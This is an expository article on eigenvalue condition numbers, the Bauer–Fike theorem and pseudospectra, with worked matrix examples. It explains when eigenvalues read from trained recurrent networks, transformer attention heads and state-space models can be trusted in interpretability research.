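# Eigenvalue sensitivity and pseudospectra: when the eigenvalues of a trained neural network can be interpreted

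## Eigenvalues, non-normal matrices and what is read from trained networks

An eigenvector of a square matrix A is a nonzero vector x that A only multiplies by a number λ, so that Ax = λx. The number λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Embree (2017), in the matrix theory lecture notes *MATH 5524*, traces the idea to Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century work on weights hanging from a string. Each eigenvector of Bernoulli's problem is a pattern in which all the weights swing in step, its eigenvalue determines how fast they swing, and every other motion is a sum of these patterns.

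Neural networks consist largely of matrices, and training sets their entries by many small adjustments. Interpretability researchers, who study how a trained network arrives at its output, use eigenvalues to summarize such a matrix in a few numbers. They read positive eigenvalues as a sign that part of the network copies its input, an eigenvalue of absolute value near 1 as a sign of memory, and a pair of complex eigenvalues as a rotation.

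These interpretations depend on the eigenvalue reflecting what the network learned, rather than an accident of one training run. Stopping training a little earlier, or rounding the weights to fewer digits to save memory, changes the matrix slightly, and retraining from a different random start may change it completely. The reported eigenvalue may not survive these changes. If a matrix is normal, a small change to it is guaranteed to change its eigenvalues only slightly. Non-normal matrices lack this guarantee, and nothing in ordinary training pushes a matrix toward being normal.

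### Right and left eigenvectors

Let B be the matrix with rows (2, −2) and (1, −1), one of Embree's examples. Multiplying B by the column vector (2, 1) gives (2, 1) back, and multiplying it by (1, 1) gives zero, so B has eigenvalues 1 and 0 with right eigenvectors (2, 1) and (1, 1). A left eigenvector y of a matrix A satisfies y∗A = λy∗, where the star turns a column into a row and conjugates any complex entries. For B, the row (1, −1) goes with eigenvalue 1 and the row (−1, 2) with eigenvalue 0. The left and right eigenvectors for the same eigenvalue point in quite different directions.

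Expanding a matrix in its eigenvectors shows what each kind does. Suppose an n-by-n matrix A has n linearly independent eigenvectors, as it must when its eigenvalues are all different. Put the right eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix V and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ. Then AV = VΛ, and so A = VΛV⁻¹. The rows of V⁻¹ turn out to be the left eigenvectors, with their lengths set so that yⱼ∗xⱼ = 1, while yⱼ∗xₖ = 0 for any two different eigenvalues. Multiplying out gives

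A = λ₁x₁y₁∗ + λ₂x₂y₂∗ + … + λₙxₙyₙ∗,

and for an input u,

Au = λ₁(y₁∗u)x₁ + λ₂(y₂∗u)x₂ + … + λₙ(yₙ∗u)xₙ.

Each term is a mode. The number yⱼ∗u measures how much of the mode the input contains, λⱼ scales that amount, and xⱼ gives the direction of the result. For B and the input (3, 1), the left eigenvectors give 2 and −1, so (3, 1) = 2·(2, 1) − 1·(1, 1). B leaves the first part unchanged and maps the second to zero, so the output is (4, 2). Applying the matrix k times only changes λⱼ to λⱼᵏ in the formula.

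An eigenvalue alone therefore leaves out which inputs excite its mode and where the output goes. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) uses eigenvalues together with their left and right eigenvectors to analyze networks that judge whether a review is favorable. For the most persistent mode, words like "amazing" and "horrible" projected onto the left eigenvector with opposite signs, while neutral words had projections near zero. The right eigenvector pointed along the line on which the network accumulated evidence about the review.

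### Stretching, normality and the Schur form

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies an eigenvector, a nonzero vector whose output is a multiple of itself. Singular values measure stretching whether or not the direction changes. A two-by-two matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse (possibly a flattened one), and its singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. The largest singular value is the operator norm ‖A‖, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. ρ cannot exceed ‖A‖, because ‖A‖ limits the stretching of every vector, including eigenvectors, but it can be much smaller. For example, B has spectral radius 1 but sends (1, −1) to (4, 2), which is √10 ≈ 3.16 times as long.

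A normal matrix, one that commutes with its conjugate transpose (AA∗ = A∗A), cannot have such a gap. By the spectral theorem, a matrix is normal exactly when it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1. Its left and right eigenvectors then coincide, and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. The symmetric matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is normal, with eigenvalues 3 and 1 along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The quarter-turn with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) is also normal, and its eigenvalues are the imaginary numbers i and −i. Normal matrices can therefore have complex eigenvalues, but Hermitian matrices (A = A∗), which include the real symmetric matrices, always have real ones.

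Every square matrix has a Schur form A = Q(Λ + N)Q∗. Q is unitary, so it changes to another set of perpendicular axes without altering lengths. Λ holds the eigenvalues on its diagonal, and N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. N is zero exactly when A is normal. *What Is a Schur Decomposition?* (2022) shows that the sum of the squared absolute values of A's entries equals the same sum for its eigenvalues plus the same sum for N's entries, so the size of N can be found without computing Q. For B, the sum is 10 for the entries and 1 for the eigenvalues, so the single nonzero entry of N has size √(10 − 1) = 3.

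Two more of Embree's examples share B's eigenvalues:

| Rows of the matrix | Eigenvalues | Operator norm | Size of the entry in N |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 (normal) |
| (0, 1) and (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (2, −2) and (1, −1) | 0, 1 | 3.16 | 3 |

A paper that printed only the eigenvalues of these three matrices would report the same result three times.

### The safe case

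Suppose a matrix A is changed by a perturbation E, which might be rounding error or the effect of another hundred training steps. If A is normal, every eigenvalue of A + E lies within ‖E‖ of some eigenvalue of A. To prove this, let z be an eigenvalue of A + E, with an eigenvector u of length 1. Rearranging (A + E)u = zu gives (zI − A)u = Eu, where I is the identity matrix, and the right-hand side has length at most ‖E‖. Split u into components along A's perpendicular eigenvectors. The matrix zI − A multiplies the j-th component by z − λⱼ. Perpendicular components cannot cancel, so (zI − A)u is at least as long as the smallest distance |z − λⱼ|. That distance is therefore at most ‖E‖.

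Weyl's inequality is the Hermitian version, and it also pairs the eigenvalues. If A and E are both Hermitian and the eigenvalues of A and of A + E are each listed from largest to smallest, the k-th entries of the two lists differ by at most ‖E‖. The same bound holds for the singular values of any matrix, normal or not. Small changes to a matrix from a trained network therefore change its singular values only slightly, but its eigenvalues are guaranteed this stability only if the matrix is normal or close to it.

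This argument fails for non-normal matrices at the step about cancellation, because components along non-orthogonal eigenvectors can nearly cancel. An extreme case is the matrix with rows (0, 1000) and (0, 0), whose eigenvalues are both 0. Changing its lower-left entry to 0.001, a perturbation of operator norm 0.001, moves the eigenvalues to 1 and −1. That is a thousand times as far as the eigenvalues of a normal matrix could move under a perturbation of the same norm, and the perturbation is only one millionth the size of the matrix.

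### The matrices whose eigenvalues researchers interpret

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a state vector h. At every step, the simplest kind multiplies h by a fixed recurrent weight matrix W, adds the new input, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. Because the network applies W repeatedly, the powers of W matter, and the usual claim is that an eigenvalue of absolute value near 1 lets the network hold information over many steps. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) uses the Schur form instead of eigenvectors, partly because Schur axes stay perpendicular however non-normal W is. It deletes chosen blocks of N and reruns the network to measure what they contributed.

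Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its own result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a weight for each earlier token, then adds a weighted mixture of those tokens' contents to the present token's stream. The paper describes these two steps with separate matrices. The QK matrix combines the vectors of two tokens into a score for how strongly one attends to the other, and the OV matrix converts an attended token's vector into what the head adds to the stream.

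Researchers usually take mostly positive eigenvalues in an OV matrix as a sign that the head copies, meaning that it raises the probability of the tokens it attends to. Elhage and colleagues warn that, because the eigenvectors need not be perpendicular, a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some token it is supposed to copy. Researchers also use QK eigenvalues as evidence about how a head selects tokens. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) takes a predominantly negative QK spectrum to mean that the head inhibits, and *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) links complex QK eigenvalues to differences in head behavior.

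The remaining two objects are Jacobians. A Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of a map, and it describes how small changes to the map's input affect its output. In a recurrent network, researchers usually compute it at a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. If the state starts slightly away from the fixed point, its displacement one step later is approximately the Jacobian times the initial displacement.

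Researchers usually conclude from a Jacobian eigenvalue near 1 at a fixed point that the network stores a memory there. Maheswaranathan and colleagues convert the eigenvalue into a duration with the formula τ = 1/|ln|λ||, the number of steps in which a decaying mode shrinks to about a third of its size. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode lasted around 1,000 tokens, while the average review was about 175 words long. An eigenvalue of 0.999 gives a memory of about 1,000 tokens and one of 0.99 gives about 100, so an error of 0.009 in λ can change the conclusion about whether the network could still remember the start of a typical review. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) examined networks trained to produce sine waves. They found a single complex pair of eigenvalues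 whose angle in the complex plane closely matched the requested frequency, and they identified that pair with the oscillation.

The Jacobian of a transformer layer relates a small change in the residual stream before the layer to the resulting change after it. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed this matrix at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex conjugate pairs, which are taken to mean that the layer rotates information in the stream while stretching or shrinking it.

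### Two separate worries

Interpreting an eigenvalue can go wrong in two ways. The eigenvalue may be poorly determined, like the zeros that became 1 and −1 above, so that the published number depends on rounding or on when training stopped. Or it may be well determined but still poorly describe what the matrix does to its inputs. Both problems arise from non-orthogonal eigenvectors, and they often occur together. Checking how far the eigenvalue moves under realistic changes to the matrix shows whether the first problem is present, but the second would remain even if every weight were known exactly.

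B has the second problem but very little of the first. For a real eigenvalue, the condition number is one over the cosine of the angle between the left and right eigenvectors. For B it is √10, so a perturbation of norm 0.001 moves the eigenvalue 1 by at most about 0.003. Recomputing the eigenvalue after rounding would give nearly the same value. But the eigenvalues 0 and 1 suggest a matrix that only preserves or erases its inputs, while B more than triples the length of some of them.

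The same mistake is possible with rotations. The matrix with rows (0, −10) and (0.1, 0) has eigenvalues i and −i, the same as those of the quarter-turn, but it sends (0, 1) to (−10, 0), which is ten times as long. A second application brings the length back to 1, and the two matrices give the same result after two steps for any starting vector.

Trefethen's (2018) lecture slides, *Nonnormality and pseudospectra*, emphasize that the eigenvalues of a highly non-normal matrix lose their significance, and say that their sensitivity is "NOT the main point". Trefethen attributes misplaced confidence in eigenvalues to most people learning about them through vibration problems and quantum mechanics, where the matrices are normal. *Pseudospectra Introduction* explains that when the eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix are nearly parallel, even a short vector can have enormous coefficients along them,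 and that its evolution depends more on how those coefficients cancel over time than on any single eigenvalue.

The ranking does not carry over unchanged to interpretability. A claim that a particular head copies, or that a particular mode stores a memory, requires an eigenvalue that persists beyond one set of saved weights, so the first worry, sensitivity to small changes in the weights, can be enough to defeat it. The second worry, that eigenvalues may not describe the first steps, matters more when the network applies the matrix only a few times. Two recurrent matrices with the same eigenvalues treat an input alike in the long run, but *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) points out that they can differ greatly over the first steps. A recurrent network reading a long review may apply its matrix enough times for the eigenvalues to dominate. In Llama 3.1 8B, a token's vector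 passes through each of the 32 layers only once, and every layer has a different Jacobian.

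## How far one eigenvalue can move: condition numbers

The derivative of an eigenvalue with respect to the entries of its matrix measures how sensitive the eigenvalue is to small changes in them. A short formula gives this derivative in terms of the left and right eigenvectors, and it yields a condition number for each eigenvalue. A cruder number covers all the eigenvalues of a matrix at once.

### The first-order shift

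Let λ be a simple (unrepeated) eigenvalue of A, with right eigenvector x and left eigenvector y. Replace A by A + tE and let the number t grow from 0, so that the perturbation E comes in gradually. Greenbaum, Li and Overton (2019), in *First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors*, prove that for small t the eigenvalue λ(t) and a suitably scaled eigenvector x(t) vary smoothly. They satisfy

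(A + tE)x(t) = λ(t)x(t).

Differentiate both sides with respect to t and set t = 0. Writing x′ and λ′ for the derivatives,

Ex + Ax′ = λ′x + λx′.

Nobody knows x′ yet, but multiplying from the left by y∗ removes it. Because y∗A = λy∗, the term y∗Ax′ on the left equals the term λy∗x′ on the right, and the two cancel. That leaves y∗Ex = λ′y∗x, or

λ′ = y∗Ex / y∗x.

A small perturbation E moves a simple eigenvalue λ by approximately y∗Ex / y∗x, with an error of order ‖E‖². The denominator is nonzero because λ is simple.

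The numerator is at most ‖y‖‖E‖‖x‖, so the first-order shift is at most κ(λ)‖E‖, where

κ(λ) = ‖x‖‖y‖ / |y∗x|.

κ(λ) is the eigenvalue condition number, which Greenbaum and colleagues trace to James Wilkinson's 1965 book on the eigenvalue problem. The perturbation yx∗/(‖x‖‖y‖), which has norm 1, attains the bound by shifting λ at exactly the rate κ(λ). Rescaling x or y leaves κ(λ) unchanged. It is at least 1, and equals 1 for every simple eigenvalue of a normal matrix.

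κ(λ) compares absolute changes. The lecture note *Sensitivity of Simple Eigenvalues* also gives a relative version, κ(λ)‖A‖/|λ|, which compares the percentage change in the eigenvalue with the percentage change in the matrix. The relative version suits rounding, because rounding errors scale with the weights.

### Why nearly perpendicular eigenvectors make an eigenvalue fragile

The matrix A with rows (1, 100) and (0, 1.1) has a zero below the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 1 and 1.1.

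| Eigenvalue | Right eigenvector x | Left eigenvector y | κ(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −1000) | about 1000 |
| 1.1 | (1000, 1) | (0, 1) | about 1000 |

The angle between the two right eigenvectors is only 0.06 degrees. The left eigenvector for 1 is perpendicular to the right eigenvector for 1.1, since yⱼ∗xₖ = 0 for different eigenvalues, so it is almost perpendicular to the right eigenvector for 1 as well. Since κ(λ) is one over the cosine of the angle between the left and right eigenvectors for λ, it is very large at λ = 1.

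To see what this does to the eigenvalue, let E have a single nonzero entry, 0.0001 in the lower-left corner. It sends the eigenvector (1, 0) to (0, 0.0001), a very short vector. But the eigenvectors of A are a poor set of axes for describing that vector:

(0, 0.0001) = −0.1·(1, 0) + 0.0001·(1000, 1).

Both terms on the right have length about 0.1, and they nearly cancel. The perturbed matrix sends (1, 0) to 0.9·(1, 0) plus a small multiple of the other eigenvector. In the eigenvector basis, the change of 0.0001 has a first component of size 0.1, so the first-order formula predicts that the eigenvalue 1 will fall to 0.9.

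Eigenvalues are fragile only when the matrix's non-normality is large relative to the distance between them, so the entry 100 is not enough by itself to cause this. For a two-by-two matrix whose Schur form has an off-diagonal entry of size ν and whose eigenvalues are a distance g apart, working out the eigenvectors gives κ(λ) = √(1 + ν²/g²) for both eigenvalues. In A, ν is 100 and g is 0.1, so κ(λ) is about 1000. Changing the lower-right entry from 1.1 to 51 while keeping the 100 would widen the gap to 50 and reduce κ(λ) to about 2.2.

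### A change of one part in a million

The exact eigenvalues of the perturbed matrix are easy to find. With δ in the lower-left corner, they are

1.05 ± √(0.0025 + 100δ).

| δ | First-order prediction | Actual eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9 and 1.2 | 0.938 and 1.162 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 and 1.11 | 0.991 and 1.109 |
| −0.00001 | 1.01 and 1.09 | 1.011 and 1.089 |
| −0.000025 | 1.025 and 1.075 | 1.05, twice |
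| −0.0001 | 1.1 and 1 | 1.05 ± 0.087i |

The norm of A is about 100, so a change of 0.0001 is one part in a million. A change of +0.0001 pushes the eigenvalues apart, and a change of −0.0001 makes them complex. Someone who read the eigenvalues of A as a mechanism would report one mode that holds its value and another that grows by 10% a step. Given the matrix with −0.0001 in the corner, they would report a slowly growing oscillation that completes a cycle about every 76 steps. Yet when the two matrices are applied once to the same input, their outputs differ by at most 0.0001 times the input's length.

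For δ = 0.0001, the first-order prediction is a shift of 0.1, but the true shift is 0.062. The prediction is too large because κ(λ) is the rate of movement only at the unperturbed matrix. As δ grows, the eigenvalues separate, their eigenvectors separate too, and the sensitivity drops from 1000 to about 447 at δ = 0.0001. At that point, the first-order term in the power series for the lower eigenvalue is −0.1 and the second-order term is +0.1, so the second-order term is too large to neglect.

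When the perturbation moves the eigenvalues toward each other, the formula underestimates the shift instead. At δ = −0.000025 the true shift is 0.05, twice the predicted one. So κ(λ)‖E‖ estimates the largest shift for small perturbations, and the shift from a finite perturbation can exceed it. At δ = −0.0001 the formula fails, because it predicts that the eigenvalues will trade places, which would leave the spectrum unchanged. In a two-by-two matrix this far from normal, a predicted shift close to a quarter of the gap between the eigenvalues is a usable warning sign, because they can collide at that point.

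The mean of the two eigenvalues is 1.05 in every row of the table, because the sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries and E has zeros on its diagonal. A perturbation that changed the diagonal could move this mean by at most ‖E‖. The claim that A has a pair of eigenvalues centered near 1.05 would therefore remain true under all of these perturbations, but a claim about either eigenvalue alone would not.

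### When two eigenvectors merge

At δ = −0.000025 the two eigenvalues coincide, and so do their eigenvectors. The matrix has only one right eigenvector direction, (2000, 1), and one left eigenvector direction, (−1, 2000), and these are perpendicular. A matrix with too few independent eigenvectors to form a basis is called defective. Since y∗x = 0, κ(λ) is infinite and the first-order formula divides by zero.

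The eigenvalue still moves by a finite amount, but no longer in proportion to the perturbation. Adding a further η to the corner of the defective matrix gives the eigenvalues 1.05 ± 10√η. If η is 10⁻¹⁰, they move by 10⁻⁴, which is a million times η. Making the perturbation a hundred times smaller makes the shift only ten times smaller. *Explicit Bounds for the Pseudospectra of Various Classes of Matrices and Operators* (Gong, Meyerson and colleagues, 2015) shows that the farthest a perturbation of norm ε can move the eigenvalue of a two-by-two defective matrix is √(Cε + ε²), where C depends on the matrix and is about 100 here.

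If n eigenvectors merge instead of two, the shift can grow like the n-th root of the perturbation. The computed eigenvalue then has only about 1/n as many correct digits as the matrix (Zeng, 2021, *Sensitivity and Computation of a Defective Eigenvalue*). The mean of the resulting cluster is usually much less sensitive. Zeng cites a result of William Kahan that bounds the mean's sensitivity by the norm of the projector onto the cluster's subspace. The mean is therefore reliable if the cluster is well separated from the other eigenvalues, but not if that norm is large.

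A trained matrix will almost never be exactly defective. Banks, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) note in *Gaussian Regularization of the Pseudospectrum and Davies' Conjecture* that matrices without a full set of eigenvectors have measure zero, so a random matrix has no chance of being one. But a matrix close to a defective one can still have very sensitive eigenvalues. In *An Eigenvalue Sensitivity Example*, Moler (2019) builds a three-by-three matrix of whole numbers, the largest of them 962, with eigenvalues 1, 2 and 3. Their condition numbers are 451, 384 and 833, even though the eigenvalues are well separated. Moler then perturbs the matrix in the direction to which the eigenvalue 3 is most sensitive, until the eigenvalues that started at 2 and 3 meet near 2.416. A slightly larger perturbation makes the pair complex.

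MathWorks' *Matrix Eigenvalue Dating Service* (2019) finds a defective matrix 0.000375 away from Moler's matrix, or about three parts in ten million of its norm. The defective matrix was constructed to have a double eigenvalue, but MATLAB returned two separate values, 2.4172 and 2.4145. Rounding in the sixteenth digit had made them differ in the third decimal place.

### The Bauer–Fike theorem

κ(λ) describes an infinitesimal change. Friedrich Bauer and C. T. Fike published a bound in 1960 that holds for perturbations of any size. Suppose A has a full set of eigenvectors, the columns of V, so that A = VΛV⁻¹. Then every eigenvalue z of A + E lies within κ(V)‖E‖ of some eigenvalue of A, where

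κ(V) = ‖V‖‖V⁻¹‖

is the eigenvector condition number.

The proof starts, as for normal matrices, from (zI − A)u = Eu, where u is an eigenvector of A + E for z. Let w = V⁻¹u be the list of coefficients of u along A's eigenvectors. Substituting u = Vw and multiplying by V⁻¹ gives

(zI − Λ)w = V⁻¹EVw.

The matrix on the left is diagonal, so the left side has length at least minⱼ |z − λⱼ| ‖w‖. The right side has length at most ‖V⁻¹‖‖E‖‖V‖‖w‖. Dividing both by ‖w‖ finishes the proof. For a normal matrix, V can be chosen to be unitary, so κ(V) = 1 and the theorem reduces to the earlier guarantee.

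For the matrix with the entry 100, κ(V) is about 2000 when the eigenvectors have length 1. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a perturbation of norm 0.0001 leaves every eigenvalue within 0.2 of 1 or 1.1. Gong and colleagues' exact formula for two-by-two matrices gives a true maximum distance of about 0.1, reached by the complex pair 1.05 ± 0.087i. The bound is too large only by a factor of two here, but it can be much looser for most eigenvalues of larger matrices.

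κ(V) also depends on how long the eigenvectors are, which κ(λ) does not. An early version of MATLAB left eigenvectors unscaled, and for Moler's matrix it gave κ(V) as about 322,000. With eigenvectors of length 1 the value is 1,769. Anyone who reports κ(V) should therefore say how they scaled V, and length 1 is the usual choice.

### A neural network matrix with an enormous κ(V)

State-space models are sequence networks whose memory follows a linear equation, h′(t) = Ah(t) + Bu(t), where u is the input and h the state. Designers often initialize A to a matrix called HiPPO, chosen so that the state stores a polynomial summary of the whole input so far. HiPPO is triangular, so its exact eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, −1, −2, −3 and so on. Each eigenvalue would ordinarily suggest a memory that fades at its own rate.

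Its eigenvectors are much less convenient. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) derives them explicitly and finds that, after rescaling the coordinates, the entries of V are binomial coefficients that grow exponentially with the size of the state. By that formula, a state of only 31 numbers gives an entry above 100 billion. Yu, Nigmetov and colleagues (2023), in *Robustifying State-space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization*, conclude that in such a case the true spectral information "becomes meaningless", because no practical computation recovers it accurately.

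Their remedy is to add a small perturbation to HiPPO and compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the result. These may be far from HiPPO's own, but multiplied together as VΛV⁻¹ they reproduce the original matrix up to the small perturbation. That is good enough for a fast implementation, because the network uses only the product. One of the models built this way averaged 87.6% on Long-Range Arena, a set of tests with very long inputs. But an interpretability researcher who took the same eigenvalues as the network's memory timescales would be describing the added perturbation as much as HiPPO.

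Banks and colleagues prove that such a repair always exists. For any n-by-n matrix A and any δ between 0 and 1, some matrix within δ‖A‖ of A has a κ(V) of at most 4n^(3/2)(1 + 1/δ). For a 64-by-64 matrix and a change of 0.1% of ‖A‖, this bound is about two million. That is large, but a defective matrix has an infinite κ(V).

### Which condition number to report

When the eigenvectors have length 1, κ(V) is at least as large as every individual κ(λ). Banks and colleagues also bound it from above:

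κ(V) ≤ √( n · (κ(λ₁)² + κ(λ₂)² + … + κ(λₙ)²) ).

The proof replaces each operator norm with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared absolute entries, which is never smaller than the operator norm. V has n columns of length 1, so its Frobenius norm is √n. The rows of V⁻¹ are the left eigenvectors scaled so that y∗x = 1, so each row has length κ(λ). For Moler's matrix, the right-hand side is 1,770 and κ(V) is 1,769.

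Together the two bounds place κ(V) between the largest κ(λ) and n times the largest κ(λ). Every eigenvalue is therefore well conditioned when κ(V) is small. If κ(V) is large compared with n, at least one eigenvalue is fragile, but we can't tell which one from κ(V) alone, and the others may be well conditioned.

Suppose the example matrix gains a third row and column, with 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. κ(V) is still about 2000, so Bauer–Fike would allow the eigenvalue 3 to move by 0.2 under a perturbation of norm 0.0001. But its left and right eigenvectors coincide, so its own condition number is 1. A finer version of the theorem, which Gong and colleagues also state, applies when the n eigenvalues are all different. Every eigenvalue of A + E then lies in a disc around one of the old eigenvalues, and the disc around λⱼ has radius nκ(λⱼ)‖E‖. Here the disc around 3 has radius 0.0003,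 and the discs around 1 and 1.1 have radius 0.3. Since the small disc does not touch the others, it contains exactly one eigenvalue of the perturbed matrix, whatever entries the perturbation has. The eigenvalue 3 is therefore reliable, even though the other two can become a complex pair, which corresponds to an oscillation.

A researcher who makes a claim about one eigenvalue should therefore report its κ(λ) and the size of the relevant perturbation. Computing κ(λ) takes little computation if the matrix is small enough to diagonalize, and MATLAB's condeig function returns the condition numbers of all the eigenvalues at once. The recurrent network eigenvalues 0.999 and 0.99 from earlier, whose memories differ tenfold in length, can be told apart only if κ(λ)‖E‖ is well below 0.009. A perturbation of norm 0.001 is tolerable if κ(λ) is 2, but if κ(λ) is 1000, the norm has to be well below 0.000009.

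An eigenvalue with a small κ(λ) can still have an eigenvector that is sensitive to perturbation. Greenbaum and colleagues bound the relative movement of an eigenvector by κ(V)‖E‖ divided by the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue, which can be large even for a normal matrix if two eigenvalues are close. For example, putting 0.0001 in both off-diagonal positions of the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1.0001 moves each eigenvalue by only 0.00006 but turns the eigenvectors by about 32 degrees. After such a change, a claim about how long a memory lasts could still hold even if a claim about which words write to it no longer did.

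## Pseudospectra: the region that nearby matrices' eigenvalues can reach

The ε-pseudospectrum of A is the set of all complex numbers z that are eigenvalues of A + E for some perturbation E of norm below ε. It shows exactly which values the eigenvalues can take under perturbations of that size. A condition number measures only how fast an eigenvalue starts to move, and the Bauer–Fike theorem only bounds how far it can go.

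Pseudospectra were invented independently at least five times, according to Trefethen (1999) in *Computation of Pseudospectra*. Embree and Carden (2012), in *Pseudospectra and Nonnormal Dynamical Systems*, trace the earliest invention to Jim Varah's 1967 doctoral thesis and the first computer plot to a 1987 paper by James Demmel.

### Three definitions of one set

A number z belongs to the ε-pseudospectrum of A if any one of these conditions holds, and each implies the others:

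- z is an eigenvalue of A + E for some E with ‖E‖ < ε.
- The resolvent (zI − A)⁻¹ has norm greater than 1/ε. (The norm counts as infinite if z is an eigenvalue of A.)
- The least singular value of zI − A, written s_min(zI − A), is below ε.

The last two agree because inverting a matrix inverts its singular values, so the largest singular value of the resolvent is 1/s_min(zI − A).

Suppose the first condition holds, and let v be an eigenvector of A + E for z, with length 1. As in the proof for normal matrices, (zI − A)v = Ev, which is shorter than ε. Since s_min is the smallest factor by which a matrix scales any vector, s_min(zI − A) is also below ε, which is the third condition. Conversely, suppose the third condition holds, and write s for s_min(zI − A). The singular value decomposition gives vectors u and v of length 1 with (zI − A)v = su. Let E = suv∗. This matrix has norm s, which is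 below ε, and (A + E)v = Av + su = zv, so z is an eigenvalue of A + E.

The second half of the proof also shows that s_min(zI − A) is the norm of the smallest perturbation that makes z an eigenvalue. Embree (2017) points out in *Pseudospectra* that this perturbation can always be chosen to have rank one. A fourth condition, often the easiest to check by hand, is that some unit vector v satisfies ‖Av − zv‖ < ε, which makes v nearly an eigenvector for z.

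### What the region adds to condition numbers

Take again the matrix with rows (1, 100) and (0, 1.1), whose eigenvalues both have condition numbers of about 1000. The two singular values of zI − A multiply to the absolute value of its determinant, |z − 1||z − 1.1|. The larger one is about 100 when z is near the eigenvalues. The ε-pseudospectrum is therefore approximately the set where

|z − 1||z − 1.1| < 100ε.

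For ε = 0.00001, this set is two separate pieces, each close to a disc of radius 0.01. At ε = 0.000025, the pieces touch at 1.05, where the two eigenvalues collided in the earlier table. For ε = 0.0001, the set is a single region that runs from 0.938 to 1.162 along the real axis and reaches 1.05 ± 0.087i above and below it.

For small ε, the piece of the pseudospectrum around a simple eigenvalue λ is close to a disc of radius εκ(λ), as Embree and Carden derive from the resolvent. We can therefore get the condition numbers from the pseudospectra, but they aren't enough to reconstruct the pseudospectra, because eigenvalues can meet under a smaller perturbation than their condition numbers predict, as these two do.

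If the ε-pseudospectrum of A has separate pieces, each piece contains the same number of eigenvalues of A + E as of A whenever ‖E‖ < ε. As the perturbation grows gradually from zero to E, the eigenvalues move continuously and stay inside the ε-pseudospectrum, so none can cross from one piece to another.

Suppose a researcher interprets an eigenvalue of 0.999 in a recurrent network as a memory lasting about 1,000 steps. If the connected piece of the pseudospectrum around it contains no other eigenvalue and stays within 0.0005 of 0.999, every perturbation smaller than ε leaves exactly one eigenvalue in that piece, and the memory still lasts at least about 670 steps. If the piece also contains the eigenvalue 0.95, the researcher can't tell which of the two modes holds the memory after a perturbation.

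### Reading a contour plot

A plot of pseudospectra usually shows the eigenvalues as dots and the boundaries for several values of ε as contours. Comparing a contour's distance from the nearest eigenvalue with its value of ε indicates how close the matrix is to normal. The Oxford University Computing Laboratory gives a mild example, an 800-by-800 matrix from a chemical reaction model. Its region for ε = 0.01 is not much wider than 0.02, the width of a disc of radius 0.01, so the matrix is reasonably close to normal.

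Let C be the n-by-n circulant matrix with ones just above the diagonal, a 1 in the lower-left corner and zeros elsewhere. It shifts the entries of a vector by one place and moves the first entry to the end. C is normal, and its eigenvalues are n equally spaced points on the unit circle. Its ε-pseudospectrum consists of discs of radius ε around those points. A matrix is normal exactly when its pseudospectrum has this form for every ε. With n = 10, neighboring eigenvalues are 0.62 apart, so the discs stay separate until ε reaches 0.31. Once discs overlap, normality doesn't guarantee that the old and new eigenvalues can be paired so that each pair is within ‖E‖, where E is the perturbation. Embree and Carden show a three-by-three normal matrix for which no such pairing exists, although each new eigenvalue is within ‖E‖ of some old one.

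Replacing the 1 in the corner of C by 0 gives a Jordan block J, which discards the first entry of a vector instead of moving it to the end. All its eigenvalues are 0, and it has only one eigenvector direction. Putting δ in the corner makes the eigenvalues the n solutions of zⁿ = δ, which lie on a circle of radius δ^(1/n). The ε-pseudospectrum of J is a disc whose radius is slightly more than ε^(1/n).

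| n | ε^(1/n) for ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε^(1/n) for ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.00000001 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 1000 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The last column shows roughly the effect of rounding in double-precision arithmetic. In *Spectral Properties of Random Perturbations of Non-Normal Toeplitz Matrices*, Basak (2025) rotated a Jordan block with n = 1000 to a random set of perpendicular axes, which leaves its exact eigenvalues at 0, and then computed the eigenvalues with Mathematica. Most of the computed eigenvalues were close to the unit circle.

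A previous-token head in a language model attends from each token to the one before it, so its attention matrix is nearly a shift matrix. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, computed the pseudospectra of such matrices. For a well-known previous-token head in GPT-2, the eigenvalues cluster near 0, except for one that the causal mask fixes at 1. The pseudospectrum, however, forms a ring near the unit circle. Shuffling the attention weights within each row gave a region of almost the same radius, so the size of the pseudospectrum does not show that the head learned to attend to the previous token.

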